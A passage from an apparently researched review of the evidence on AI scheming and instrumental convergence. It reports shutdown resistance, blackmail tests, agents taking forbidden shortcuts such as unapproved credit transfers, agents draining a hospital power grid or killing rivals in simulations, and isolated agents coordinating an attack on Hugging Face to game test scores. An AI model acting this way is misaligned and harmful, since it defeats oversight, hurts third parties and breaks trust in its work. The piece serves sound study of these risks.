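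Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They object that many claims rely on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also think researchers too readily describe models as having beliefs and desires.

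Some critics argue that many shutdown tests simply give a model conflicting instructions in a menacing scenario. They compare this to instructing a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity. The comparison fits Palisade's original test, which didn't specify which instruction took priority. It fits Grok 4 less well, because that model resisted shutdown in 67% of runs even after the researchers had addressed the conflict.

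Critics have objected to the blackmail test, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their supplementary materials that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. The test shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Some researchers would rather act on weak evidence than miss a catastrophe. Summerfield and colleagues reply that judging evidence by the size of the danger encourages groupthink and damages the field's credibility. They don't claim scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They mainly recommend using proper controls, and a later benchmark does much of what they ask for.

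### Changing one condition at a time

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a budget shortfall threatens to slow a cloud service. The agent can scale back services and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval, a shortcut the prompt never mentions.

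Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. These are the counts for six of the conditions, each covering 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
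| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is good evidence that the models used the shortcut as a means to an end, because a model that tried every available tool would have kept using it after it stopped being useful. Raising the stakes had no effect, but blocking the official route increased violations ninefold. Even then, the models avoided the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs and usually left the task unfinished.

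A later review confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 69 of those 83, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document that set out the limit, before it acted. Misread instructions therefore probably don't explain most of these cases, although opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it.

Training also matters. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had the same assignment and options. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

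Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most violations. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4. Giving the models an approved way to report being stuck also reduced it to 4, so in this case an extra option for the AI benefited the simulated company.

### Telling a goal from a mistake or a habit

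If an AI has misread an instruction, a clearer instruction should change its behaviour. If it keeps running only to finish an assigned task, it should accept shutdown once the task is done. A habit learned in training could persist despite a clearer instruction and a finished task, but it should depend on how closely the situation resembles training, and it may differ greatly between models given the same task.

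An AI with an independent goal would pursue it across unrelated tasks, even when this made its assigned work worse, and would look for new means when the usual ones stopped working. None of the tests in the table clearly shows this pattern. Protecting another model from shutdown comes closest, since it served no obvious task, but a habit of helping friendly partners would explain it equally well. A habit that guides an AI's plans in many new situations is also hard to tell apart from a goal.

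Testing a model at different stages of training can show where a tendency comes from. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers saved during training and published. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged whether each answer contained that kind of reasoning.

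The rate was 25.0% after the model trained on example answers and 38.2% after it trained on preferences between answers. In the next stage, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, the rate peaked early at 46.1% and fell to 11.8% by the end. This fall suggests that training for results does not always strengthen the pursuit of convergent means.

The evidence is limited because the model only wrote answers and never acted. Two judge models agreed on just 55% of the answers at the peak, so its exact height is uncertain. They agreed on 88% at the end, which makes the low final rate more reliable. The researchers also capped answer length, so if later training made the model reason for longer, some of the decline could come from answers that were cut short.

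### Competition over scarce resources

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) simulates a situation like the one in the argument from scarce resources. Four copies of a language model have to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt warns them that using the grid directly harms people. The agents' goal of surviving is unrelated to the patients' needs.

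In the scarce version, all four agents could survive by sharing the battery equally. Scarcity still led nearly half of the 11 models to use the grid substantially more, though Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly used the grid in any condition. The agents also rarely cooperated, giving each other almost no power.

Some models used the grid up to 36 times per simulation, even when every agent started with enough power to survive. That many uses would bring in 360 units, but four agents need only 52 to survive all 13 turns, so the excess can't have been for survival. It seems more likely that the models habitually collected whatever was available, which would still have hurt the patients.

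In another simulation, Masumori and Ikegami (2025, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*) placed pairs of agents on a grid with little energy and no food, and did not tell them to survive. Each agent could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials.

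GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. A stable goal of staying alive shouldn't depend so much on one word, so GPT-4o may have been following patterns from stories about starvation. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without that wording.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure through deadly poison. Compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o but stayed at 100% for three other models. An agent could refuse without having a survival instinct if it expects to die before it can deliver the treasure.

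Agents can also waste a scarce resource without any conflict between their goals. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with limited capacity. An agent scored a point for using it when there was room, or for holding back when there wasn't. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated group overloaded it 91.5% of the time, yet some agents in that group scored in 84.2% of their rounds. They presumably scored mostly by holding back rather than by taking the resource from others. When capacity was plentiful, the sophisticated groups overloaded the resource less often than the simple ones.

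*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that agents with the same correct information crowded onto one newly available resource and left others underused. Telling them how many agents were competing did not solve this. In a related group task, giving each agent its own random number helped because the agents stopped making identical choices. In Stavrianos's terms, these are losses from poor coordination, and independent goals aren't needed to explain them.

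*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested language model agents in a network-sharing game and in a game where companies choose how much to produce and high output lowers the price for everyone. The agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and presented the game as one where both sides could gain. This fits the argument that the prospect of future deals can outweigh the gains from a single betrayal.

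In most of these simulations, using energy only lowers a number. *The Energy Society* (2026) ties energy use to the text agents generate, so thinking uses up the energy they need to survive. Real systems face a similar constraint because their computing time is limited. But how an AI competes with other AIs is weak evidence of how it would treat a person who owned the resource.

### The incidents of 2026

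In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part.

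METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, although an early explanation was that they were trying to steal its solutions. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. This resembles the blocked condition in *Instrumental Choices*, except that the victim was real.

The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks, so misread instructions don't explain it well. OpenAI wanted genuine solutions, while the agents pursued a passing score. These goals weren't fully independent, because a genuine solution would have satisfied both, but they diverged when no genuine solution existed. Harris and Suo warned that a high reward correlation can hide this kind of disagreement.

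The agents didn't always put their own scores first. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail but gave the others useful information. At least some of these agents already believed they had lost their chance of passing, so they were risking less. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*.

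METR's conclusions about motives are tentative. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and they said these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that, except where noted, this left out nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic has reported similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to investigate what motivated the agents in serious cases and how training and deployment produced those motives. These investigations could help distinguish a learned habit of chasing scores from a more general goal.

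### When developers restrict their own systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work on advanced models and limited access to some capabilities, citing safety. These measures reduced what the AI systems could do, which at first sight is the best choice in Harris and Suo's model for a human who can choose the AI's position before knowing its goal.

However, some of the limits apply mainly to people. If a company lets only a few customers use a model's hacking abilities, it may be worried about the other customers rather than the model's goals. A pause in training also delays the company's work and may reduce its revenue, so the company limits some of its own options along with the AI's.

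Readers also can't tell from the restrictions what the developers believe about their systems' goals. As the one-step game and the power plant example showed, there are reasons to limit even an AI that acts at random or sometimes malfunctions. A developer worried about ambiguous instructions or bad habits from training could have taken the same steps as one who feared an independent goal.
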